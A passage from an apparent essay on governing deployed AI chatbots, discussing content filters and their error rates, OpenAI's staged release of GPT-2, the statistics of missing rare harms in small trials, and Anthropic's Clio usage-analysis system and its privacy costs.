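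A block list preserves most of that value, but developers can only forbid what they have thought of, so the block list has the same gaps as the list of harms it is based on.

Either kind of list also needs enforcement, which is never perfect. Tamkin and colleagues compared the decisions of Anthropic's automatic filters with a language model's own ratings of how worrying the conversations were. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and harmless questions about computer security.

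The same filters missed many conversations that did break the rules. They flagged 60% of a group of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes. A missed conversation doesn't always mean the user got the forbidden content, since Claude may have refused. But a company that bans a foreseen harm should expect to stop only some cases and to obstruct some innocent users.

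### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release gives a developer time to discover harms while few people have access, or while the public has only a weaker model. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. In February it published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

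The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers about nine months to study the smaller versions. It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Any lack of reported misuse could be because the smaller models were not very good, the company's fears were exaggerated, or misuse went undetected. Other people can also end a delay early, as two researchers outside OpenAI did that August when they released their own copy of the full-sized model.

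A limited release can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a company watches 10,000 conversations with a new model and sees no cases of a particular harm. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual 95% standard, because the chance of seeing no cases at that rate is 0.9997^10,000, or about 5%. If the product later had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 cases daily.

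Watching more conversations reduces this uncertainty, but a short trial misses slow harms such as emotional dependence, even with a million participants. Early users may also differ from later ones. For example, software developers who join a waiting list are probably less likely than the general public to ask a chatbot about an eviction notice.

### Learning from what people do

Once a model is in use, its developer can study what people want from it instead of guessing. Anthropic built its Clio system to do this without staff reading everyone's conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description for analysts to browse.

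Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate. A large developer can afford to find out how people use its model.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested it for risks but knew it couldn't anticipate them all, so it ran Clio on computer-use conversations and refined its safeguards. This approach is close to what Collingridge recommended. It is less clear how often it reveals a harm that nobody had imagined. The abuses that Tamkin and colleagues describe in detail are search-engine spam, sexual role-play and resold accounts, which are all familiar.

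The data are more clearly useful for setting priorities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. It estimated that, for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is about one conversation in 1,300, but more than 27 million a year. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, where the risk was minimal, so a team that began with the most popular use would have begun with a low-risk one.

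Usage data can also correct exaggerated fears. Many people expected students and employees to hand their assignments over to ChatGPT entirely. Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025) reports that Deming found less of this than he had feared and described use as "more wholesome and practical than I expected". But counting requests can't settle how common this is, because a student who wants to understand an equation and one who wants to copy the answer may type the same words. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model has no information about whether a task is homework, and software that sorts the conversation afterwards usually has none either.

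Studying conversations reduces users' privacy. Clio normally discards small groups of conversations, which might identify someone, but Anthropic switches off this protection in safety investigations so it can trace and ban accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information even from Clio's summaries.

Discarding small groups also hides rare behaviour, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding an isolated case of extreme misuse. Their published results leave out business customers, so they would not cover the housing charity's chatbot.

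Even a record of every conversation would leave out what people did next. The charity's logs might show that a tenant asked for a polite letter about repairs and got one, but not that the landlord ended the tenancy two months later. An adviser on the charity's phone line might hear about it, and the company that made the model could find out by asking the charity.
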